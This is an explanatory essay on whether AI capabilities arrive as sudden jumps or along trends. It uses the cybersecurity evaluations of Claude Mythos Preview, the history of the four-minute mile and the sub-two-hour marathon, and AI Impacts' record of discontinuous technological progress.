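# Do AI capabilities arrive suddenly or gradually, and does one broken barrier bring down others?

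## What counts as a jump, a trend and a cascade

Some researchers who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) expect new abilities to arrive abruptly, with little warning from earlier systems. Others think most apparent surprises fit trends that anyone could have plotted in advance. Researchers also disagree about whether a first success sets off further successes or whether those would have come anyway. People have long had similar arguments about ships, explosives and the four-minute mile.

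A dispute in computer security involves both disagreements. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Two weeks later Sherman (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos just broke the four-minute mile in cyber offense*, told security chiefs that a barrier had fallen and that many others would follow. Others saw the model as a continuation of the existing trend. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May, pooled the public security tests and placed the model 0.75 months (about three weeks) ahead of trend. In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the lead at about seven months, with a 90% interval from three to thirteen.

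Some of that disagreement arises because the two sides measured different things. An attacker needs two skills, which security researchers treat separately. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that someone could misuse, such as a place where too much input overwrites the computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack, for instance by finding the exact input that gives the attacker control of the machine. Epoch AI found a large advance in exploit development and much weaker evidence of one in discovery. The rest of the disagreement is about how to interpret a new result in light of earlier ones.

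### Three patterns that look alike

Take an invented score that rises by six points every half-year until July 2025. The table continues it in three different ways.

| Date | Steady trend | Jump | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| July 2024 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| January 2025 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| July 2025 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| January 2026 | 124 | 136 | 130 |
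| July 2026 | 130 | 142 | 142 |
| January 2027 | 136 | 148 | 154 |

Suppose a regulator decides that a score of 120 calls for special precautions. That score is a threshold, a level on a measured scale that someone has chosen to treat as important. All three series pass it in January 2026, and a newspaper would report the same event in each case, but on the steady trend progress has simply continued at the same pace. A jump is a result well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. In the jump column, progress then returns to its old pace. A change of slope is a lasting change in the pace of progress. In this example, the pace doubles and stays doubled.

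The natural unit for the size of a jump is time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out a procedure that this research group applied to historical technologies. Take the progress since the last data point, divide it by the past rate, and subtract the time that actually passed. For January 2026 in the jump column:

- Past rate: (118 − 100) ÷ 18 months = 1 point per month.
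- New progress: 136 − 118 = 18 points, which is 18 months' worth at that rate.
- Time elapsed since the last point: 6 months.
- Size of the jump: 18 − 6 = 12 months ahead of trend.

AI Impacts illustrates the same calculation with a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and is now at 800. That is a hundred years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the new point is 95 years ahead of the trend. Catching up with the trend doesn't count, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress all at once, the jump is zero.

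The same calculation puts the change-of-slope column six months ahead of the old trend in January 2026, so it looks like a smaller jump at that point. By July 2026 the two columns hold the same number. Only the later points distinguish them. After the jump, the lead over the old trend stays at 12 months, while after the change of slope it grows from 6 months to 12 and then 18. AI Impacts therefore waits for two surprises in a row before treating a faster pace as the new trend.

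A jump can be hard to tell from a new trend, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, found in the spring of 2026. AISI tracks the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This is called the model's time horizon. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then beat both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute could not yet tell whether this was "an isolated break from existing rates of progress" or a new trend.

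Epidemiologists face the same choice when they ask whether a new law changed people's health, and they have a standard equation for it:

Y = a + bT + cX + dTX

For the invented series, let T count months from July 2025 and let X be 0 up to that date and 1 afterwards. Then a is the level in July 2025 (118), b is the old rate (1 point a month), c is the jump and d is the change of slope. The steady trend has c = 0 and d = 0, the jump column has c = 12 and d = 0, and the change-of-slope column has c = 0 and d = 1. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, advise researchers to decide which pattern they expect before looking at the outcome. Someone who picks the best-looking pattern afterwards will often mistake chance for an effect. Their example is Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. The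 original investigators assumed an immediate drop in hospital admissions for acute heart trouble, because the short-term effects of smoke fade fast, and the data showed a fall of about 11%. Hardly anyone arguing about AI models commits to a pattern beforehand.

### Which trend, on which scale

Whether a model is "ahead of trend" also depends on which trend it is compared with. *Claude Mythos #3*, a newsletter post from April 2026, relays the technology writer Ramez Naam's argument that Anthropic's new model broke the trend line for the company's own models, but across all companies only moved Anthropic from behind the leader to narrowly in front. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that this comparison meant much. Either baseline can be appropriate, depending on whether the question is about a speed-up at one company or across the field.

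Then there is the scale. Single AI tests rarely last long enough to establish a trend, because of saturation: the best systems come to score so high that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI notes that this can happen well below 100%, since faulty questions put a ceiling on the score. A capability index is one way round the problem. It combines many tests into one score, so that models of different dates can be compared. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 179 models and 38 tests with the formula

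score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula has a consequence for the present question: if C rises in a straight line, the score on any one test creeps, then shoots up, then flattens. A person watching that one test would see a burst of progress that the index does not contain.

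The index can also show a change in the rate of improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterward. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they required for a detection. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also produced a false positive in 38% of the simulated histories where the rate had not changed, so one surprising model is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

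### A task with 32 steps

A milestone is a stated achievement that a system either has or has not reached, such as completing a given test from start to finish. Milestones like this can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ends the run. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, the whole task succeeds with probability p^32.

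| Success per step | One run succeeds | At least one of ten runs succeeds | All ten runs succeed | One run, with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 29% | under 0.1% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 88% | under 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.98 | 52% | over 99% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 72% | over 99% | 4% | over 99% |

If the failure rate per step starts at 20% and halves every six months, the chance of finishing rises over two years from under 0.1% to 3%, 19%, 44% and then 67%. Anyone who records only finished runs will see almost none at first and then a rapid increase, even though the failure rate kept halving at the same pace.

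AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, whose best run had already reached step 28, according to *How good is Mythos?* Counting only finished runs, which rose from zero to three, hides the progress that earlier models had made. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this partial progress visible by grouping the 32 steps into nine stages and giving credit for each.

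Real systems depart from the independence assumption in both directions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the formula "only a baseline". The most important departure is recovery. If a system notices each failed step and tries it once more with the same odds, a 90% step becomes a 99% step, because both tries fail only one time in a hundred. The chance of finishing then rises from 3% to 72%, as the last column shows. A modest gain in catching mistakes can therefore raise the chance of finishing as much as a large gain in skill, and it too would look like a sudden arrival.

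The hard part of correcting an error is noticing it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also use a simple mathematical model to show how recovery affects survival. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal. About one run in ten survives 100 steps without recovery, compared with about six in ten when there is a 25% chance of recovery at each step.

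Success can also cluster. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If success on each task were independent, it would have passed 35% of the 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which counts only the final answer and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that copes with the early steps in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones.

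Errors also cluster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, and estimates that something similar lay behind 20% to 48% of failures on three sets of agent tasks. This makes p^32, which treats the 32 steps as independent, a poor forecast for any particular model, but long tasks still magnify small changes in reliability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives an extreme example. At 99.99% reliability per step, a system would almost never complete a million independent steps without an error. The paper's system completed the task by splitting it into single steps and having agents vote to correct errors along the way.

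### Five dates for one milestone

The date when AI "became able" to do something can reasonably be defined in five ways. The earliest is the date of the first demonstration, which is a single success in any number of attempts. This date depends on the number of attempts as well as the system's ability. In the table above, a system with a 3% chance of success per run has a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The date also depends on the computing budget. AISI found that the new model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and expected more computing to help further.

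Reliable performance comes later, sometimes much later. At 99% per step, all ten runs succeed only 4% of the time. Wan and colleagues gave 19 models each task five times. When one success in five counted as a pass, the models scored within seven percentage points of each other. When all five attempts had to succeed, their scores spread over 44 points. Dating a capability by its first demonstration therefore puts the weakest of these models nearly level with the best, while dating it by reliability may put the weakest far behind.

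Affordable performance is also a separate matter. In the same study, GPT-5.5 beat a cheap open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) by 3.6 points on the longest chains, at about 22 times the cost. General availability is the date when ordinary customers can use the system. Companies sometimes announce results months earlier, and *How good is Mythos?* acknowledges that this skews its comparison, because it dates the new model by its announcement and all the others by their general release. If a company announces a model four months before releasing it, dating the model by its announcement adds four months to its apparent lead.

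Widespread use comes last. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute some of the disagreement among forecasters to confusing the three. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

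### Why others follow, and how to test for a cascade

When several groups reach a milestone soon after the first, there are three possible explanations. One is that the first success serves as an existence proof. It shows that the milestone can be reached, so rivals who had doubted this now try, or find the money to try. Sherman relies on this explanation when he writes of the four-minute mile that "the barrier was never physical".

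Another is a method that others can copy. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a plausible case. Companies adopted the approach quickly, and Ho and colleagues report that every model to push the frontier after October 2024 was of this kind. (Their estimated date for the speed-up, April 2024, falls some months before these models appeared, which suggests how loosely such dates should be held.)

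The remaining explanation is a common cause, meaning that a shared input, such as better training methods or more computing power, produces both the first success and the ones that follow. Sherman also gives this explanation in the same post. He says that the model's security skills grew out of general improvements in reasoning and coding, and that every company making its models better at coding is also making them better at exploiting security flaws. If he is right, the later successes would have come at about the same time even if the first model had never existed.

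In the strict sense, a cascade is a run of further advances that happen because of the first one and would otherwise have come later or not at all. Closeness in time does not prove this, so we also have to check whether the later advances came sooner than expected from the earlier trend, and whether comparable fields without a celebrated first sped up as well.

Suppose that, on the old trend, the second success was due 12 months after the first, but it came after 5, which is 7 months early. Suppose also that results in a neighbouring field with no famous breakthrough were running 6 months early. A common cause then probably explains most of the 7 months, and the first success accounts for about one.

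Public health researchers use comparison groups for the same reason. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) starts from a Scottish pilot scheme in which police officers carried naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose. Its simulations pair Glasgow, which had the scheme, with Edinburgh, which did not. Subtracting one city's overdose deaths from the other's removes the effect of anything that changed deaths in both. In the simulations, analysing that difference was among the most robust methods, particularly when the model included a flexible curve for time.

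AI has no clean comparison field, one that a first success elsewhere would leave unaffected. The same general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and search for security flaws, so a first success in one field may draw money and attention into all of them. The comparison field would then speed up too, and the test would understate the cascade. It helps to check when the followers began their work. If a rival model appears three weeks after the first but took months to train, the proof that the feat was possible contributed little to it, whatever the neighbouring fields were doing.

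## The four-minute mile and the two-hour marathon

In a post on 21 April 2026, Sherman, who works for the security company Sysdig, compared Claude Mythos Preview with Roger Bannister. He wrote that everyone had thought a four-minute mile impossible until Bannister ran one in 1954, that "dozens of runners" matched him in the next two years, and that only their own doubts had held them back. He concluded that a whole field of AI models would follow Anthropic's. Race results are enough to check most of his claims about running. A second case came five days after his post, when two men ran a marathon in under two hours, a barrier with much the same reputation.

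### Ten men in two and a half years

Bannister, a 25-year-old junior doctor, ran a mile in 3:59.4 in Oxford on 6 May 1954. The Australian John Landy ran 3:57.9 in Finland 46 days later, which officials rounded up to 3:58.0, and nobody else broke four minutes that year. Three more men did so in 1955, all in one race. In *The Roger Bannister Effect* (Science of Running, 2017), the running coach Steve Magness counts ten men after two and a half years, so the number at Sherman's two-year mark was somewhere between five and ten. Magness warns that some motivational websites claim 24 men did it within a year. Just over 2,000 men have now broken four minutes, but it took decades to reach that number.

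Nor was Bannister's run a jump ahead of the earlier trend. A reader's list of mile records under Legends Revealed's *Was the 4 Minute Mile Really Considered an “Impossible” Feat?* runs from 4:07.6 in July 1933 to 4:01.4 in July 1945. The AI Impacts calculation then goes as follows:

- Past rate: 6.2 seconds in 12 years, or about 0.52 seconds a year.
- New progress: 4:01.4 − 3:59.4 = 2.0 seconds, which is 3.9 years' worth at that rate.
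- Time elapsed since the last record: 8.8 years.
- Size of the jump: 3.9 − 8.8 = −4.9 years.

Bannister was about five years behind the old trend. The record got back to it only in 1958, when Herb Elliott ran 3:54.5.

That result depends heavily on the early 1940s, when two Swedes, Gunder Hägg and Arne Andersson, took turns breaking the record and lowered it by five seconds in three years. Someone could reasonably treat those years as the exception and use the much slower rate from 1933 to the start of July 1942. At that rate, the rest of the Swedes' improvement was a jump equal to about 28 years of progress, and Bannister's run added about four more. So either there was no jump in 1954, or there was a small one after a much larger one that is little remembered outside athletics.

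### Who thought it was impossible

Legends Revealed collects the stock versions of the "impossible" story, in which scientists tell runners that the human body cannot run a four-minute mile. The site's own view, for which it cites no sources, is that sportswriters promoted this claim to the public and that scientists were divided on it. People inside the sport thought that a four-minute mile was only a matter of time. Barss (2018), in *Does the brain get in the way of superhuman feats?*, still used the story to introduce a book on endurance. His example of something truly "physically impossible" was a marathon in under two hours, though he was setting up a question, not making a forecast.

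In his 1955 memoir, Bannister rejected the story, and what he did before the race supports him. Ten days before the Olympic 1,500 m final of 1952, he ran three-quarters of a mile in 2:52.9, which he considered equivalent to a four-minute mile. He finished fourth in the final, spent two months wondering whether to give up running, and then set himself the goal of being the first to run a mile in under four minutes. In May 1953 he ran 4:03.6. He said that race made him realise that the mark "was not out of reach". The remark suggests that he had had some doubts, but his own running removed them a year before anyone broke four minutes.

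His rivals were close too. The American Wes Santee ran 4:02.4 in June 1953. Landy ran 4:02.0 at the end of that year, then made three more attempts in early 1954, each time finishing between 4:02.4 and 4:02.6. Bannister followed these attempts from England and expected each one to succeed. He also knew that Landy would soon travel to Finland to try again, so he chose to race in early May. Both men were trying to break four minutes before anyone had shown it was possible, so they had little to learn from such proof.

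### The other distances

If Bannister set off a cascade, the mile should have improved faster after 1954 than distances with no famous barrier. Science of Running makes this comparison. The table gives its figures, with the total gain converted to a percentage so that the events can be compared.

| Event | Record that stalled | Next improvement | Later record | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m | 1:46.6 (1939) | 1:45.7 (1955) | 1:44.3 (1962) | 2.2% |
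| 1,500 m | 3:43.0 (1944) | 3:42.8 (1954) | 3:36.0 (1958) | 3.1% |
| Mile | 4:01.4 (1945) | 3:59.4 (1954) | 3:54.5 (1958) | 2.9% |
| 5,000 m | 13:58.2 (1942) | 13:57.2 (1954) | 13:35.0 (1957) | 2.8% |
| 10,000 m | 29:35.4 (1944) | 29:28.2 (1949) | 28:30.4 (1956) | 3.7% |

The mile is in the middle of these records, all of which stalled in the 1940s and fell in the 1950s. The marathon record followed much the same pattern, dropping from 2:25 to 2:20 in 1952 and to 2:15 by 1958.

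The 10,000 m record began to move in 1949 and the marathon record in 1952, before anyone had run a four-minute mile, so something was already speeding up distance running. Later records at other distances are weaker evidence against the psychological story, because those runners had heard about Bannister's mile at Oxford and it may have influenced them too. Chris Chataway, one of his two pacemakers that day, broke the 5,000 m record later in 1954. Comparisons between fields of AI have the same weakness.

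The 1,500 m gives a sharper test because it is almost the same race. A mile is about 109 metres longer, and runners slow down slightly over the extra distance, so the usual conversion multiplies the 1,500 m time by 1.08. A four-minute mile therefore corresponds to a 1,500 m time of 3:42.2, which was not a famous barrier. If fear of the four-minute mark had been holding milers back, they should have been running the 1,500 m faster than 3:42.2.

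| Year | 1,500 m record | Mile time it implies | Fastest mile so far | Difference in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3:45.8 | 4:03.9 | 4:04.6 | +0.7 |
| 1943 | 3:45.0 | 4:03.0 | 4:02.6 | −0.4 |
| 1952 | 3:43.0 | 4:00.8 | 4:01.4 | +0.6 |
| 1954 | 3:41.8 | 3:59.5 | 3:58.0 | −1.5 |
| 1955 | 3:40.8 | 3:58.5 | 3:58.0 | −0.5 |
| 1956 | 3:40.6 | 3:58.2 | 3:58.0 | −0.2 |
| 1957 | 3:38.1 | 3:55.5 | 3:57.2 | +1.7 |
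| 1958 | 3:36.0 | 3:53.3 | 3:54.5 | +1.2 |

Runners had also stalled at 1,500 m. Hägg ran 3:43.0 in 1944, two other men equalled it in 1947 and 1952, and nobody beat it until 1954. Nobody ran under 3:42.2 until after Bannister's race. Magness points out that nobody believes in a mystical 3:43 barrier, and concludes that runners were stuck at 3:43 and at four minutes for the same reasons.

The last column is a little less tidy than he allows. Between 1952 and 1954 the mile improved by about two seconds relative to the 1,500 m, as we would expect if a mental barrier had fallen. But by 1957 the difference had swung back, and a rough conversion factor can easily be wrong by a second. The figures therefore allow for a small effect in 1954 that had vanished by 1957. Any such comparison could also miss an effect, because the same men ran both distances. If pessimism about the mile made them train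 less hard, it would have slowed them over 1,500 m too.

### War, a ban and new coaches

Magness attributes the long pause to the Second World War. Swedish runners could keep racing while most of their competitors could not, and many talented athletes elsewhere died or came home injured. In 1946, just as everyone else was starting again, the authorities banned the two best milers, Hägg and Andersson, for taking money, which the amateur rules then forbade. Hägg was 27 and had set his mile record less than a year earlier. In the 1950s, on this account, athletes returned in full numbers, and coaches such as Franz Stampfl, Arthur Lydiard and Percy Cerutty modernised training.

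The war and the ban explain the stall well, but they explain the speed of the later progress less well. For that, Magness relies on the coaches, whom he names without showing how much their methods helped. Still, the mile record was back on its 1933–1945 trend line by 1958, roughly as one would expect if an interrupted sport had resumed its earlier progress.

The war weakens one of Magness's arguments. In 1942 Hägg ran 5,000 m in 13:58.2, becoming the first man to break the round-number barrier of 14 minutes. Few runners followed him, and his record stood for 12 years. Magness calls this "the perfect counter example", but he can hardly use the war to explain why records stalled and then count the lack of followers as evidence about psychology. The nine peacetime years after 1945 are better evidence for him than the 12 years as a whole.

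### What is left for belief

Magness returned to the subject in the spring of 2026 in *The Belief Effect...Actually*, which accepts that belief affects performance, but only when the example is someone close to the runner. Three of the first five men under four minutes were British, and all three had the same coach, Stampfl. Two of them, Chataway and Brian Hewson, did it a year after Bannister. On this view, a runner who keeps up with a record-breaker in training every week has good reason to think he might do the same, and much more reason than a stranger who reads about it in the newspaper.

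The cluster of runners around Stampfl suggests that belief mattered, but they also shared his training method. Chataway and Hewson may have improved because they were more confident, because they trained better, or because they raced against fast runners. We can't tell which from the order in which the five men broke four minutes.

Magness also draws on laboratory and field psychology. Albert Bandura found that watching someone else succeed raises people's confidence in their own abilities, and that the effect depends on how similar that person seems. Henk Aarts and Peter Gollwitzer studied goal contagion, in which people take up a goal after watching someone else pursue it, often without noticing. In the most useful study for the present question, researchers deceived cyclists about their pace. The cyclists beat their personal best when they raced an on-screen figure set 2% faster than it,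 but their performance collapsed when the figure was 5% faster.

As Magness describes it, none of this research followed a record over time or counted the athletes who came after a famous first. The cycling result allows a rough check on Landy, the runner whose case best fits the belief story. In four attempts, he had run between 4:02.0 and 4:02.6. Bannister's 3:59.4 was 1.1% faster than Landy's best, well within the margin that had helped the cyclists go faster. Six weeks later Landy, who had seemed stuck, improved by more than four seconds. But he had also gone from the end of a long Australian season to a summer meeting in Finland, and Bannister had been expecting him to run a sub-four mile since January. An elite miler also probably has less in reserve than a cyclist in a laboratory. Belief may account for some of those four seconds, but Landy is a single runner, and the records at other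 distances make a large effect across the sport unlikely.

### Two men in eleven seconds

The marathon offers a fresh test, because its barrier fell after decades of argument over Bannister. Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won the London Marathon on 26 April 2026 in 1:59:30. Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia, running his first marathon, finished in 1:59:41, and Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in 2:00:28. All three beat Kelvin Kiptum's October 2023 record of 2:00:35, according to *Ratified* (2026), in which World Athletics, the sport's governing body, confirmed the new record.

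Taking 65 seconds off a marathon record sounds like a leap, and it was a modest one. From about 2:15 in 1958 to Kiptum's time in 2023 the record fell by 13 seconds a year on average. Sawe's improvement was worth nearly five years at that rate and came after two and a half, which puts him a little over two years ahead of trend. (An average over 65 years hides fast and slow spells, so this is only a rough figure.)

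The existence-proof explanation cannot apply to Kejelcha, because he was already running at a sub-two-hour pace before Sawe had finished. But the two men had each other to race against. In World Athletics' *In his words* (2026), Sawe recalls seeing Kejelcha late in the race and says that "he was giving me that morale to keep pushing". Sawe ran the first half in 1:00:29 and the second in 59:01, and pulled away from Kejelcha only in the last mile. He had tried for a record in Berlin in 2025, in unfavourable weather, but in London he had meant only to defend his title. A few days after the race he told reporters, in a remark that Magness quotes, "I didn’t believe, but I was well prepared."

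The table lists the men's winners of the main marathons that followed. The times are from Athletics Podium's *Majors 2026 Review* (2026), except Valencia's, which is from World Athletics' *Ngetich wins marathon debut, Deriba takes title in Valencia* (2026).

| Race | Winner | Time | Slower than Sawe by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Addisu Gobena | 2:04:42 | 5:12 |
| Berlin, 27 September | Guye Adola | 2:02:50 | 3:20 |
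| Chicago, 11 October | Amos Kipruto | 2:01:09 | 1:39 |
| New York | Andreas Almgren | 2:06:01 | 6:31 |
| Valencia, 6 December | Tesfaye Deriba | 2:03:11 | 3:41 |

Nobody came close to two hours. Kipruto's time in Chicago made him equal fifth on the all-time list, according to World Athletics' *Feysa and Kipruto triumph in swift Chicago races* (2026), so only Kiptum and the three men in London had ever run faster. By 6 December, Sawe and Kejelcha were still the only men to have run under two hours in an official race.

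The autumn was a poor test, mainly because the men most likely to run that fast were hurt. In August, the Associated Press reported that Sawe had pulled out of Berlin with an injury (*Marathon world record holder Sabastian Sawe is injured*, 2026). He had stress fractures in both shins and in December still had no date for a comeback (Serrano, *Sabastian Sawe lesión*, 2026). Kejelcha withdrew injured from Valencia three weeks before the race (Mile. A Minute., *Injury forces Kejelcha to withdraw from Valencia Marathon*, 2026). Kiplimo started as the favourite in Chicago but faded badly and missed the podium (Kemigisa, *Kiplimo fades late as Kipruto claims Chicago Marathon crown*, 2026). Rain in Valencia made the times slower than expected (Diario de Navarra, *Deriba da la sorpresa y Ngetich prolonga su idilio con Valencia*, 2026), and New York's course is hard. Top marathon runners also race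 only a few times a year, whereas Landy could attempt a fast mile every few weeks.

Seven months after Bannister's race, two men had run a mile in under four minutes. So far the same number have run a marathon in under two hours, seven months after Sawe's race.

### Shoes, drinks and company

Almost as soon as Sawe had finished, people began offering explanations other than willpower. Delayed Gratification's *A matter of time* (2026) describes running forums where people credited the shoes or advances in nutrition. Some suspected doping, after a series of cases among leading Kenyan runners. Sawe had anticipated that suspicion and put himself through a strict testing programme to show that he was clean, according to the Associated Press.

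Shoes, drinks and pacing are plausible common causes. Modern racing shoes combine a thick, springy foam with a stiff plate, and the leading manufacturers all make them. The day before the race, a scientist from the sports nutrition company Maurten prepared eight bottles with Sawe, each measured for a particular point on the course. Two friends set the pace for most of Bannister's mile, and Kejelcha ran beside or behind Sawe for most of the marathon.

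Runners in events with no two-hour barrier also improved, some of them before London, as we would expect if inputs like these were lifting the whole sport. In March Kiplimo set a half marathon world record of 57:20, and in August Kejelcha lowered it to 56:51, as A Mile. A Minute. reports. John Korir won the Boston Marathon, also before London, in 2:01:52, taking 70 seconds off a 15-year-old course record. In July Josh Kerr ran a mile in 3:42.66, breaking a record that dated from 1999. In Chicago three women finished inside 2:15 in the same marathon for the first time. Sawe's 1:59:30 cannot have contributed to Kiplimo's record or Korir's win, because he ran it after both.

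Sawe had the shoes, the drinks and the company all at once, so his time alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A common cause also doesn't easily explain why two men broke two hours on that particular morning and none did in the next seven months, although injuries, weather and luck may be enough to account for that.

### 2019 or 2026?

Before Sawe, the Kenyan Eliud Kipchoge had covered the marathon distance in 1:59:40, in Vienna in October 2019. Teams of pacemakers took turns running in formation around him, and the event did not meet the rules for a record. World Athletics therefore describes Sawe as the first man to break two hours in a "record-eligible" race.

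How quickly others followed the first sub-two-hour marathon depends on whether the count starts in London or Vienna. In London, the next man finished 11 seconds later. But it had taken six and a half years for anyone to follow Kipchoge's 2019 run in Vienna, which showed that a person could cover the distance in under two hours, and the official record was still 2:00:35 in 2023. Vienna is the right starting point for testing whether proof that a feat is possible helps others achieve it, and measured from there, the effect was slow at best.

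The mile nearly had the same problem. In June 1953 Bannister ran 4:02.0 in a race arranged by his friends. Chris Brasher, one of his pacemakers in Oxford a year later, jogged until Bannister had lapped him, so that he would be fresh enough to set the pace at the end. British officials refused to accept the time as a national record, and Bannister later wrote of his relief that he had not broken four minutes "under such artificial circumstances". If he had run just over two seconds faster, people would now be arguing about whether the four-minute mile fell in 1953 or 1954. There are also claims of sub-four-minute miles from as early as 1770, on a London street that slopes slightly downhill. The date of an AI milestone is open to the same dispute whenever a system first succeeds with many attempts, a huge amount of computing or outside help, and only later under ordinary conditions.

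### What carries over to AI

The running record suggests that when several rivals are close to a mark and all trying to pass it, others will probably pass it soon after the first one does. By early 1954, at least three men had run within about 1% of four minutes. Anyone who knew that could have predicted a successor within months, without assuming that the first success would change what other runners believed was possible. A similar prediction for AI would depend on how close other companies' models were before the first success, and whether those companies were already working on the same capability.

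Sherman's comparison also needs rivals who thought the feat impossible, and in 1954 the leading milers did not. It needs many quick followers too, but no more than one runner followed in the first seven months after either barrier was broken. Even if his history were right, how quickly runners follow one another would be a poor guide to software. A runner who wants to match Bannister has to train his own body for years. Once a company publishes the parameters of a capable model, thousands of people can use the same ability within days, whatever they believed before. But a rival company that has to build its own model needs money, chips and months of training, however confident it is.

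Sherman's forecast that such AI abilities would be widely available within 9 to 12 months comes from researchers who track how quickly models improve, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with Bannister.

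## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Some inventions have far surpassed their predecessors in a single step. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The first nuclear weapons exploded with the force of roughly 4,500 times their weight in TNT. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts collected cases like these to help judge whether AI was likely to leap past human ability. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a leap would be more likely than gradual progress to catch people unprepared and to shift a lot of power at once.

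### Fitting the old trend

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, from a cash bounty and from image searches for graphs with abrupt bends. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for something with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton that one worker could clean of seeds in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. (Grace's write-up says 37 at the start and 38 at the end.)

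AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress, so the result depended on the trend it assumed. Unless the data clearly required another shape, the researchers treated the trend as either linear, gaining the same amount every year, or exponential, gaining the same percentage. They calculated the past rate as the average between the previous record and an earlier one, usually the point where the current trend seemed to begin. They reconsidered the trend at every new record, since a series that looks straight in 1850 may look curved by 1900. They left out records with fewer than two predecessors because there was no earlier trend to compare them with.

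A jump counted as moderate if it was worth ten to a hundred years of progress and large if it was worth more. A researcher then judged by eye whether each jump was robust, meaning that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Most of the jumps failed this test. The Eiffel Tower, for example, was about 10,000 years ahead of trend for the tallest structure ever built, but that record had barely moved since the Middle Ages, so there was hardly a trend to depart from.

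### Ten events worth more than a century

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that produced large, robust jumps. The sizes below are approximate.

| Event | Record it broke | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Fastest short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
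| Second working Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Fastest short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Highest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Fastest passenger crossing of the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Fastest military delivery across the Atlantic | 500 |
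| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Another five events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years, including the Burj Khalifa skyscraper and the Eiffel Tower. The Eiffel Tower counts because it was 54 years ahead when the researchers compared it only with structures still standing at the time. A further 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, and often a hundred, but the trends were too noisy or sparse for that to mean much.

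Several famous inventions are not among the sudden jumps. Penicillin produced no jump in any of the syphilis figures, and American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been widely used. AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-labelling contest and drew many researchers to neural networks, was a few years ahead of the previous trend, but that trend was very short. Chess programs improved so evenly that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph.

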